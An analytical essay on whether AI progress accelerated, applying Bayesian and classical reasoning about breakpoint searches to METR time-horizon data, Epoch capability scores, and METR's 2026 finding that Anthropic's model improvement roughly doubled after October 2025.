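Bayesian and classical statisticians disagree about why searching for a date is a problem. Suppose two analysts each watch 12 releases and see nine land above the trend and three below. One planned to check exactly 12 releases. The other planned to stop at the third release below the trend, which happened to be the twelfth. If each release is equally likely to land on either side, the first analyst's one-sided p-value is 0.073 and the second's is 0.033, so only the second can report a significant result at the 0.05 level, even though both saw the same data.

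Many Bayesians consider this absurd. Under the likelihood principle, which they accept, the evidence in the data depends only on the likelihood, which is how probable each hypothesis makes the data that actually occurred. The two analysts have the same likelihood, so they should reach the same conclusion. On this view, it doesn't matter that an analyst would have picked a different breakpoint if the chart had looked different.

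The analyst still has to account for the search over break dates. A factor of 24 correctly compares a break on 8 April 2024 with no break, however the analyst chose the date. But the claim that progress sped up covers many other possible dates, and each needs a share of the prior probability. Counting only dates in 2024 as plausible would raise the averaged factor from 2.3 to about 6. The higher figure would be justified only if the analyst had good reasons to expect a break in 2024 before seeing the data.

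The principle applies to all the relevant data, not just the part an analyst chooses to analyze. Dropping models from before 2024 because they make the trend look slower removes evidence, and so does reporting METR's time horizons while leaving out WeirdML V2. If readers see only selected results, the likelihood has to include the probability that the analyst would have selected them, so the analyst's habits matter again.

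An analyst who fixes a prior over every candidate break date in advance can check the Bayes factor for a break as often as they like. If the trend is steady, the chance that the factor ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This limit assumes that the analyst has the right model of a steady trend, and it fails if they report the factor for the best date instead of the average across all dates.

Classical statisticians can still object that nobody can check whether a prior of 4 to 1 is right, whereas anyone can measure a false-alarm rate by simulation. This is a good reason to publish the Bayes factor separately from the prior, so that readers can apply their own odds. To judge Epoch's breakpoint, both classical and Bayesian statisticians need the full dataset and the complete list of dates that Epoch searched.

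### Beliefs should not rise on average

Bayesian reasoning also gives a simple check on an analyst's habits. Conservation of expected evidence requires that, before a release, the change an analyst expects in their estimate, averaged over the possible results, be zero. An analyst who expects the next model to raise their estimate on average should raise it now.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has sped up. A strong release has a 70% chance of happening if progress has sped up and a 30% chance if it hasn't.

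| Next release | Chance | Belief afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 38% | 36.8% | +16.8 points |
| Ordinary or weak | 62% | 9.7% | −10.3 points |

Multiplying each change by its chance gives a rise of 6.4 points and an equal fall, so the average belief stays at 20%. An analyst who updates only after strong releases would expect their belief to rise by 6.4 points with every release, before learning anything about the next model.

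The same holds for estimated rates. In the earlier example of refitting after impressive releases, about 16% of models prompted a refit, and the estimated doubling time typically fell from six months to 4.5. If the analyst believes the faster rate after those releases, the other 84% of models should, on average, lower the estimated rate enough to offset those increases. That means lengthening the doubling time to about 6.4 months after a typical ordinary release, but few people publish an update when a model performs about as they expected.

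Conservation of expected evidence applies to the average revision, so upward revisions can still be more common than downward ones if the downward ones are larger. A run of revisions in one direction can also happen by chance. If upward and downward revisions are equally likely, the chance of five upward revisions in a row is 1 in 32. A forecaster with a longer run has probably been updating too little each time, and should make a larger correction now instead of waiting for the next surprising model.

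## Judging the claim that progress sped up in 2024

The best-known claim of a recent speed-up was tentative at first. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and added that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". Many models have come out since then, so anyone can now test the claim on data they hadn't used.

### What METR claimed in March 2025

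The long-run rate came from 13 models, six of them from 2024 or early 2025. The two newest, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both lay above the long-run line. Kwa and colleagues wrote that the gap was hard to distinguish from noise, although it remained when they scored the tasks in other ways.

The choice of trend made a large difference to the forecast. With all the data, the central estimate for reaching a one-month time horizon was late 2029. With only the 2024–2025 trend, half of the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028, which is two to two and a half years sooner.

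Estimates of the 2024 doubling time ranged from about three months to four months, the figure given in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025). Six models, from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, set records on the original suite between May 2024 and February 2025. A line fitted to these six has a doubling time of 122 days, with an ordinary 95% interval of 88 to 198 days. Without GPT-4o, the doubling time is 151 days.

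That interval narrowly excludes the long-run rate of 212 days. But the 2024 trend attracted attention because the newest models were above the old line, and the interval doesn't allow for this. The same paper also contained evidence of steady progress. A fit to models from 2023 onwards, without the very short tasks, gave 191 days, close to the rate since 2019.

Kwa and colleagues suggested that the speedup came from developers starting to train models with reinforcement learning to carry out long sequences of actions. They thought this would probably raise the growth rate, but it could also be a one-time boost from easy gains. If the growth rate rose, later models should stay close to a line that doubles about every four months, whereas after a one-time boost, growth should fall back to one doubling every seven months.

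### The next nine months on the original suite

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the last model in the paper, had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025. The record would have reached about 147 minutes by late November if it had doubled every 196 days, or about 264 minutes if it had doubled every four months. Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, had a measured horizon of 289 minutes. This is closer to the faster trend's prediction, but the 95% interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes includes both predictions.

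The 196-day rate is also slightly unfair to use, because METR calculated it with the 2025 models included. The rate on record in March 2025 was 212 days. This table applies it to every later record on the original suite, with all horizons in minutes:

| Model | Doubling every 212 days | Doubling every 4 months | Measured (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 66 | 75 | 94 (48–165) |
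| Grok 4, July | 87 | 121 | 109 (48–235) |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August | 95 | 141 | 114 (56–215) |
| GPT-5, August | 96 | 142 | 138 (68–281) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November | 135 | 257 | 173 (81–411) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November | 137 | 264 | 289 (110–1,268) |

All six models did better than the slow prediction, which typically missed by 0.58 doublings, compared with 0.31 for the fast prediction. However, every model's interval includes both predictions. A line fitted to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and these six models has a doubling time of 147 days, with a 95% interval of 103 to 255 days, so nine months of new data were not enough to tell whether progress had sped up.

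The intervals for single models probably make the test look weaker than it was. Kwa and colleagues point out that the errors are highly correlated between models, since a suite with unusually easy tasks raises every horizon at once. Such shared errors have less effect on the growth from one model to the next. The main exception is the newest model, whose interval had such a high upper limit because the suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more.

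People who followed the data closely at the time were only partly convinced that progress had sped up. ryan_greenblatt had thought that a big scale-up of reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate.

### The revised suite and the releases of 2026

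In January 2026 METR replaced the suite, and the same test gives a much clearer answer on the new one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes there. The records after it are again in minutes, with intervals where METR's announcements gave them:

| Model | Doubling every 212 days | Doubling every 4 months | Measured (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 71 | 80 | 121 (74–201) |
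| GPT-5, August | 103 | 152 | 214 (117–480) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November | 144 | 274 | 237 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November | 146 | 283 | 320 (170–729) |
| GPT-5.2, December | 155 | 312 | 394 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 186 | 428 | 719 (318–3,960) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April | 227 | 606 | at least 960 |

The slow prediction is below all four intervals, and the fast prediction is inside all four. Every prediction starts from the same estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these aren't four independent confirmations. If that estimate was too low, the predictions for all the later models are too low as well. But the slow prediction for Claude Opus 4.6 would fall inside that model's interval only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 103 minutes, near the top of its own interval of 32 to 106 minutes.

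Only the last two models came out after METR had fixed the suite. The estimates from before March 2026 may also be too high, because METR later corrected its curve fitting, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. That is only about a third of a doubling. The figure for Mythos Preview is the least precise, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on this suite.

Record results can be partly luck, so the models that didn't set records are a useful check. GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 came out in early 2026 with horizons of about six hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol came out in June with 11.3 hours. All four were between the two predictions and well above the old trend. For GPT-5.4, the predictions were 3.4 and 8.4 hours, and its horizon was 5.7 hours.

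By November 2026, METR had moved to new, harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days), close to the 104 days Kwa and colleagues estimated from 2024 models. Their 27-hour horizon was measured on different tasks than the 60-minute horizon above, but the growth rate doesn't depend on comparing the two.

This result is hard to reconcile with a one-time boost. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, forecast that the pace would return to seven-month doublings by the end of the year, once reinforcement learning used a large share of computing budgets and its share could no longer grow so fast. METR's November estimate shows no such slowdown, although an average over many months would be slow to reflect a very recent one.

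The doubling time since 2019 is a poor guide to whether progress sped up in 2024, because the early models keep the long-run average slow even when recent progress is much faster. The estimate was 212 days in March 2025 and 196 in January 2026. According to Poleg, who charts METR's data, it was still about 188 days for a set of 26 models up to April 2026, compared with about 129 days since 2023.

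### An apparent slowdown at 80% success

METR also estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In March 2025, this horizon was about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, but their doubling times were almost identical, at 213 and 212 days. In early 2026, commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the two doubling times had diverged. Progress at 80% seemed to have returned to its old pace after o3.

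METR's numbers supported them at first. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon rose from 24 to 70 minutes, doubling every 191 days, while the 50% horizon doubled every 115 days. One commenter suggested that noise had inflated the newest 50% estimates.

But o3 was an unusually strong model at 80%, so it is a bad starting point. Starting one record earlier, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 10 minutes, gives a doubling time of 123 days. Then Mythos Preview reached 186 minutes, and even the rate since o3 rose to one doubling every 121 days.

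The 80% figure for Mythos Preview, three hours, may be the best single test of the March 2025 claim, because it is well within the range the suite can measure. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives 38 minutes at the old rate and 101 minutes at the four-month rate, both well below three hours.

### How much of the speed-up came from the new tasks

The revised suite makes progress since 2023 look faster, and nearly nine tenths of the difference comes from its lower estimate for GPT-4's November 2023 version. On the original suite, that model had a horizon of 8.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes two years later, or one doubling every 147 days. On the revised suite, the estimates are 3.6 and 320 minutes, or one doubling every 116 days.

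More recent growth is nearly the same on both task suites. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 115 days on the old tasks and every 113 days on the new ones. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% with the new tasks, but GPT-5 came between these two models, and the comparison uses only the endpoints. The change of tasks can exaggerate a trend that starts in 2023 or early 2024, but it can't explain the fast growth in 2025.

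The early estimates are questionable for several reasons. The original suite had many tasks that took people under 30 seconds and many that took over four minutes, but few in between, and GPT-4's horizon fell close to that gap. Changing the evaluation software also shifted some models' estimates. When METR ran the old tasks on its new software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 56 to 59 minutes. GPT-4o helps set the starting level for a trend "since 2024", so its lower estimate makes that trend steeper.

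A similar problem affected METR's first check on an outside benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, horizons doubled about every 70 days in 2024. But Kwa and colleagues found that the benchmark's annotators had underestimated how long the easiest problems took people, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and growth look faster than it was. The short doubling time is therefore poor evidence that progress sped up.

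### Crossing the easy stretch

Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, which suggests another explanation. A small gain in ability could let a model complete tasks across that whole range, which would look like a burst of progress. In METR's own data, Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time on 5-to-15-minute tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Difficulty may therefore rise so little because the recorded time on such tasks reflects this overhead more than difficulty.

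The crossing happened almost entirely in 2024:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon on the revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 3 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 11 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 19 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 38 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |

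From GPT-4o to o1, the horizon doubled every 77 days, even faster than the 89 days in METR's fit since 2024. But the measured frontier had not grown in the year before GPT-4o. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon doubled every 184 days, or every 222 days on the original suite. Both figures are close to the long-run rate. Much of the speed measured in 2024 came from starting the window after a year without growth.

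Progress after o1 is better evidence of a change, because the later models were past the easy stretch. Eight models set records above 30 minutes on the revised suite between December 2024 and February 2026. A line through them has a doubling time of 113 days (95% interval 92 to 147). Without Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model and the one with the least certain estimate, the doubling time is 121 days (95% interval 95 to 166). Both intervals exclude 196 and 212 days. The intervals don't account for errors that the models share, but the start date depends on the tasks rather than on which models did well.

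For tasks that take people less than two minutes, difficulty also rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. GPT-2 had a horizon of about 2 seconds in February 2019, and GPT-3.5 reached 36 seconds in March 2022. The horizon therefore doubled roughly every nine months, so the later rate was more than twice as fast. This comparison is rough because it rests on very few early models and assumes that a doubling is about equally hard at both ends of the scale.

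Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results weakens the idea that the easy stretch created the bend. Besides correcting the horizons, they estimated each model's ability directly from which tasks it solved. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996 (1 is a perfect match). METR fits one smooth curve to a model's results on tasks of every length, so a flat stretch in the middle has only a limited effect on the estimate. The corrected horizons, by contrast, rise quickly through the stretch.

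METR's published numbers may therefore be a better guide to the pace of progress than to the length of task a model can do. Nguyen and Fithian say they don't dispute the exponential growth. Their finding is a good reason not to take a rise from 4 to 15 minutes literally, but it doesn't cast doubt on the faster rate after 2024.

### Errors in the human task times

The remaining measurement concern is that METR may have got the human times wrong. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler found changes of less than 10%. Changes of that size would move a doubling time of 113 days to between about 102 and 124 days, still far from 196.

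The errors would have to grow with task length to create the speed-up. A true doubling time of 196 days would appear as 113 only if tasks recorded as ten times longer were really about 3.8 times longer. Such a large and consistent error seems unlikely, but it can't be fully ruled out for the longest tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

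ErnestScribbler suggested that stronger programmers may have worked on the harder tasks, which nobody outside METR can test without more data. If so, they would have finished those tasks sooner than the programmers who timed the easier ones would have, and long tasks would appear shorter than they should. Correcting for this bias would make progress look faster.

Kwa and colleagues described another bias with the same effect. METR counts only successful attempts, and people often fail or give up on long tasks, so the recorded times come from people who were probably quicker than average. This shortens the recorded times most for the longest tasks, which hides some of the growth.

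### Does the scale have equal steps?

A more basic objection, which applies to every measure of AI capability, is that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. One extra point might represent a trivial gain or a huge one, depending on what the model can now do. Judging whether progress sped up requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts of progress, and no benchmark is known to have one.

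A different scale could remove the acceleration. Horizons doubled about every nine months before 2022 and about every 113 days after o1. Suppose a new scale counts each doubling above 30 minutes as only 0.42 of a doubling below that point. The ranking of the models stays the same, but the two rates become equal. The test results cannot show that this scale is wrong. A defender of METR's scale needs a reason from outside the tests to use human working time, such as its link to the value of the work.

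The objection is weaker against the out-of-sample test, because a model that beats a prediction on one scale also beats it on any other scale that keeps the models in the same order. GPT-5.4's 5.7 hours is more than the predicted 3.4 hours on all of these scales. The prediction itself does depend on the scale, because it comes from extending a straight line through the logarithms. The test therefore shows that this forecasting rule began to forecast too low, which is what a forecaster needs to know, but not that underlying AI ability grew twice as fast.

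Agreement between measures doesn't answer the objection, because it applies to all of them. Epoch AI's warning that the speed-up might not extend much beyond programming and mathematics also applies to METR's results, since METR's tasks are mostly software. METR did find exponential growth in other fields, with time horizons that differ greatly between fields, but exponential growth alone doesn't show that the rate changed in 2024.

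### Which parts of the claim held up

Kwa and colleagues were right to hedge. In March 2025, six models were too few to establish a faster rate, and removing one of them changed the estimated doubling time from 122 days to 151. Anyone who then presented a four-month doubling time as a finding went beyond the evidence, even though it turned out to be quite accurate.

Later data confirmed that growth had become faster than the long-run trend. The best evidence comes from models released after the claim, especially those from 2026, which METR measured on tasks it had already chosen. The faster rate has also lasted too long for a single jump in 2024 to explain it. *METR Time Horizons* treated the January 2026 update as confirmation too early, because the update's new estimates were mostly for models people had already seen. However, releases in the following months supported its conclusion about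 the pace so far.

The evidence for the date is much weaker than the evidence for the speed-up. During 2024 the leading models were crossing the part of the scale where horizons are hardest to interpret, after a year without measured progress. The data fit a change in early 2024, but they fit one around the release of o1 in December almost as well. "Progress has been faster since about 2024" is safer than "progress sped up in 2024".

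The size of the speedup depends on the measure. A reasonable estimate is that METR's time horizons have doubled roughly every 110 to 130 days since the end of 2024, compared with about every 200 days over the whole period. The speedup is larger relative to the years before 2022 and smaller relative to the original suite's rate since 2023.

Much of this uncertainty no longer matters for forecasting when models will complete month-long tasks. The horizon in November 2026 was 27 hours, and reaching 167 hours takes about 2.6 more doublings. At METR's current rate, models would get there around September 2027, within the range that the 2024–2025 trend gave in March 2025. Even if growth now fell back to one doubling every 212 days, they would get there around the end of May 2028, well over a year before the long-run trend's central date of late 2029. Neither date is exact because the new tasks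 differ from the old ones, but at either rate, a forecaster who had relied only on the long window would now have to predict an earlier date.

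## Judging the claim that Anthropic's progress doubled after October 2025

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. This claim is harder to check than the one about 2024, because it rests partly on models that Anthropic has never released and on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### What METR measured

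METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks before publishing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees, reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training and headcount, and took no payment.

The published trend uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, describes an index covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, and few overlap with Epoch AI's public data, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ones. METR's fit includes both released and unreleased Anthropic models, whose scores rose by about 29 points a year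 after October 2025, 1.9 times the earlier rate.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main fit | 1.9 |
| 95% interval | 1.5–2.8 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the 95% interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit about equally well. Overall, METR judged that the rate of progress had doubled on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Not everyone on the team agreed with the central estimate.

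Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures and forecasts. METR's judgment may therefore have better support than the AECI trend alone, but readers can't check the redacted evidence.

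### October 2025 and the dates around it

Anthropic had reported a bend near this date seven months before METR did. In its April evaluation of Mythos Preview, it compared three breakpoints, with slopes in AECI points a year:

| Break at | Released | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
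| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the break from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, ten weeks later, more than doubles the ratio, because Mythos Preview then determines most of the later slope. The two autumn dates give similar answers, so a doubling doesn't depend on the exact day. But Anthropic made this comparison with Mythos Preview already in the data, so only models from after April 2026 can test an autumn 2025 break out of sample.

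The start of the earlier period matters too. Brinsa reports that a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is. The public ECI shows how much. The next table fits a hinge with its bend on 1 October 2025 to Anthropic's record-setting models, using scores that Epoch AI published for releases up to July 2026:

| First model in the window | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
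|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2, July 2023 | 12.5 | 19.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 13.2 | 18.5 | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 9.0 | 19.8 | 2.2 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an unusually strong model for its date, and Anthropic's top score rose only 5.1 points in the seven months after it. Starting the window with that model raises the calculated speed-up from 1.4 times to 2.2 times. METR's earlier period begins in March 2024, close to the table's second row, so METR did not pick the start date that exaggerates the change most.

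The choice of baseline matters in practice because one of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that models from July had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

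The fastest sustained rate is a different baseline from the average rate since March 2024. From June 2024 to February 2025, Anthropic's public ECI record rose at 17.3 points a year, close to the 18.5 since October 2025. Eight months may be too short to count as sustained, and the rate was probably partly due to luck, since the period was picked for being the fastest. Still, a ratio of 1.9 to the average rate can't show whether Anthropic has doubled its fastest sustained rate.

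News reports simplified the comparison further. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) reported that Anthropic was working about twice as quickly as it had a year earlier. The faster trend had already begun at that point, according to METR's dating.

### Splitting the frontier by developer

A frontier series combines several companies, so it can steepen even if none of them speeds up. Suppose one developer improves by 10 points a year and a rival, 10 points behind, improves by 15. After two years the rival takes the lead, and the frontier's slope rises from 10 to 15 points a year. Combined revenue shows a similar effect. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's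 share of the total grew.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, applied this check to the ECI. On nostalgebraist's reading, the 2024 break in the industry frontier was really a break in OpenAI's models, which sped up about twofold and then led the field. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024. They had their own break of about the same size in late 2025, and because their earlier slope was slightly higher, Anthropic then caught up. Two doublings at two companies do not make the industry four times as fast.

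Epoch AI's public scores support the first half of this argument better than the second. These are the slopes of straight lines through each company's own records, in points a year:

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to August 2024 | 2.0 | 10.7 |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | 14.1 | 12.4 |
| October 2025 to mid-2026 | 19.9 | 18.5 |

OpenAI's slope rose sharply in September 2024, when it released its first reasoning models, though GPT-4's unusually high score makes OpenAI's earlier slope look very low. Anthropic's slope hardly changed at that point. In late 2025, both slopes rose by about 40 to 50%, which looks more like a change across the industry than one company catching up.

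Each slope comes from only four or five models, and Anthropic's latest slope has a standard error of about 4.5 points a year. The result also depends on counting only models that set a company record. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, scored slightly below OpenAI's April record. Including it lowers OpenAI's latest slope to 15.0, which would mean that OpenAI's pace has barely changed since 2024. Including Claude Opus 5, which also just missed its company's record, lowers Anthropic's slope only to 17.7. With both models included, the pattern is much closer to nostalgebraist's account.

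METR's own estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from every developer. Lorica (2026) lists this drop among the assessment's main limitations in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's speed-up, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

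If nostalgebraist is right, METR's claim about Anthropic can still be true, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a second doubling for the whole industry. The shape of the trend isn't enough to identify the cause. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI, while METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

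### Fitting a jump beside a slope change

A hinge cannot represent a one-off jump, so it turns the jump into a steeper slope. Suppose the underlying rate of progress stays at 15 points a year, with a new model every two months, and a single jump of 10 points comes in April 2026. If the earlier trend is known exactly, a hinge at October 2025 shows a speed-up of 1.9 times when the jump happens. It still shows 1.8 times in October 2026 and 1.5 times in October 2027.

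The remedy is to add a term for the jump to the hinge model:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ) + d × J

J is 0 before the proposed jump and 1 afterwards, so d is the size of the jump in points. If the change in slope, c, stays large when d is free to vary, a jump alone doesn't explain the data.

With Anthropic's twelve public records since Claude 3 Opus, the result depends heavily on Claude Fable 5, the first model of the Mythos class in the public series:

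| Model fitted | Slope, points a year | Jump at Fable 5 | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 14.7 | none | 28.6 |
| Bend in October 2025 | 13.2, then 18.5 | none | 19.4 |
| Jump only | 14.1 | 4.5 points | 12.6 |
| Bend and jump | 13.4, then 16.1 | 3.7 points | 10.6 |

A one-time jump fits the public data better than a change in the trend's slope, and including both in the fit reduces the estimated speed-up from 1.4 times to 1.2 times. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the jump affects only one model, so it can match that model's score exactly. Fable 5's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

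The unreleased models are evidence against a one-time jump. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate, but argues that the internal models rule this out. Adding the newest ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. If progress had only jumped once, in spring 2026, the estimate should have slowly fallen as later models were added. METR also rejected the view that a jump alone explains the data, and Brinsa reports that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible.

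In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart without trend lines, with public models only, with Opus models only, and with the largest model family available at each date. Expecting a substantial jump at Mythos, dprkay then fitted a trend with both a jump there and a change of slope. The later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview. The acceleration remained when dprkay left out the Mythos models. The other models rose at 34.8 points a year, perhaps because Anthropic could use Mythos to train them.

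These fits suggest that a jump explains some but not all of METR's 1.9. The data can't distinguish 1.63 from 1.9, since both lie inside METR's interval. After a year in the earlier example with a release every two months, adding the jump term triples the standard error of the slope change. dprkay also tried these versions after seeing the chart, so forking paths are at least as much a problem for 1.63 as for 1.9. dprkay concluded that METR is right about the current rate, but that the speed-up was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

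People have had a similar argument about OpenAI. METR found a kink around March 2026 in data on how well OpenAI's models predict text after their initial training. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the default explanation should be a one-off gain, because OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training and then applied two years of research at once. Fitting a steeper line through the kink is not enough to refute this explanation.

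### What a full correction would need

To test the claim, an analyst would first have to search every plausible date for both a bend and a jump, then run the same search on simulated steady trends, which outsiders can do with the public scores. For the twelve records, a bend in October 2025 has a p-value of about 0.07 if the date was chosen in advance, but correcting for the search could raise it to as much as 0.3. A bend at Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 fits equally well, with a later rate 2.5 times the earlier one. The public records therefore don't establish that a bend occurred, or when, although twelve models are too few to show that the rate stayed the same.

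For a model that Anthropic never released, METR uses the date when most employees could use it. An analyst needs to date older models the same way, because companies often use a model internally before releasing it. If the analyst dated only the recent models two months earlier, a steady 15 points a year would look like 15 points in ten months, an apparent speed-up of 20%. The analyst also needs a complete list of internal models, including any that disappointed, because adding only the successful ones would overstate the rate of progress.

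Measurement error is hardest to handle at the top of the scale. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its score less certain, and the same problem probably affects its successors. Errors at the start of the later period matter as much. An earlier version of Epoch AI's index gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's last record before October 2025, a score of 142.5. The current version gives it 146.9, a difference equal to about four months of progress at the old rate. A proper simulation would re-estimate all the scores together, since a change to one benchmark can change many models' scores at once.

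Anyone can run these checks on the public ECI or redraw METR's chart as dprkay did. But only Anthropic or an evaluator with similar access can recalculate AECI with different benchmarks, confirm the internal dates, or say which models are missing.

### Evidence that would separate the readings

The readings imply different gains over the next year. On AECI, METR's trend would add about 29 points between October 2026 and October 2027. dprkay's version, with a jump and a slope change, would add 27 to 29, so these two differ mainly in how they describe the past. A jump followed by the old rate would add only about 15. By April 2027, the gap between a lasting speed-up and a jump alone would be about 7 points, large enough to detect with a few new models if the analyst compares each with earlier models of the same class.

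Testing nostalgebraist's argument requires releases from companies other than Anthropic, because the argument implies that Anthropic will continue at its new rate. If OpenAI's record scores on the public ECI keep rising at about 14 points a year, the change at Anthropic in late 2025 was probably specific to that company. If they rise at closer to 20 points a year, the industry has probably sped up a second time. Google DeepMind's models would provide another check.

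Anthropic could help readers judge the claim sooner by publishing the AECI score and internal availability date of every model since March 2024, including the ones it shelved, and the slope ratio for every candidate breakpoint. It could also publish a version of the index that leaves out benchmarks its newest models have nearly maxed out. Scores and dates would probably reveal less about how Anthropic trains its models than the measures it redacted. If METR registered the October 2025 break and both slopes now, each new release could be used to test them.
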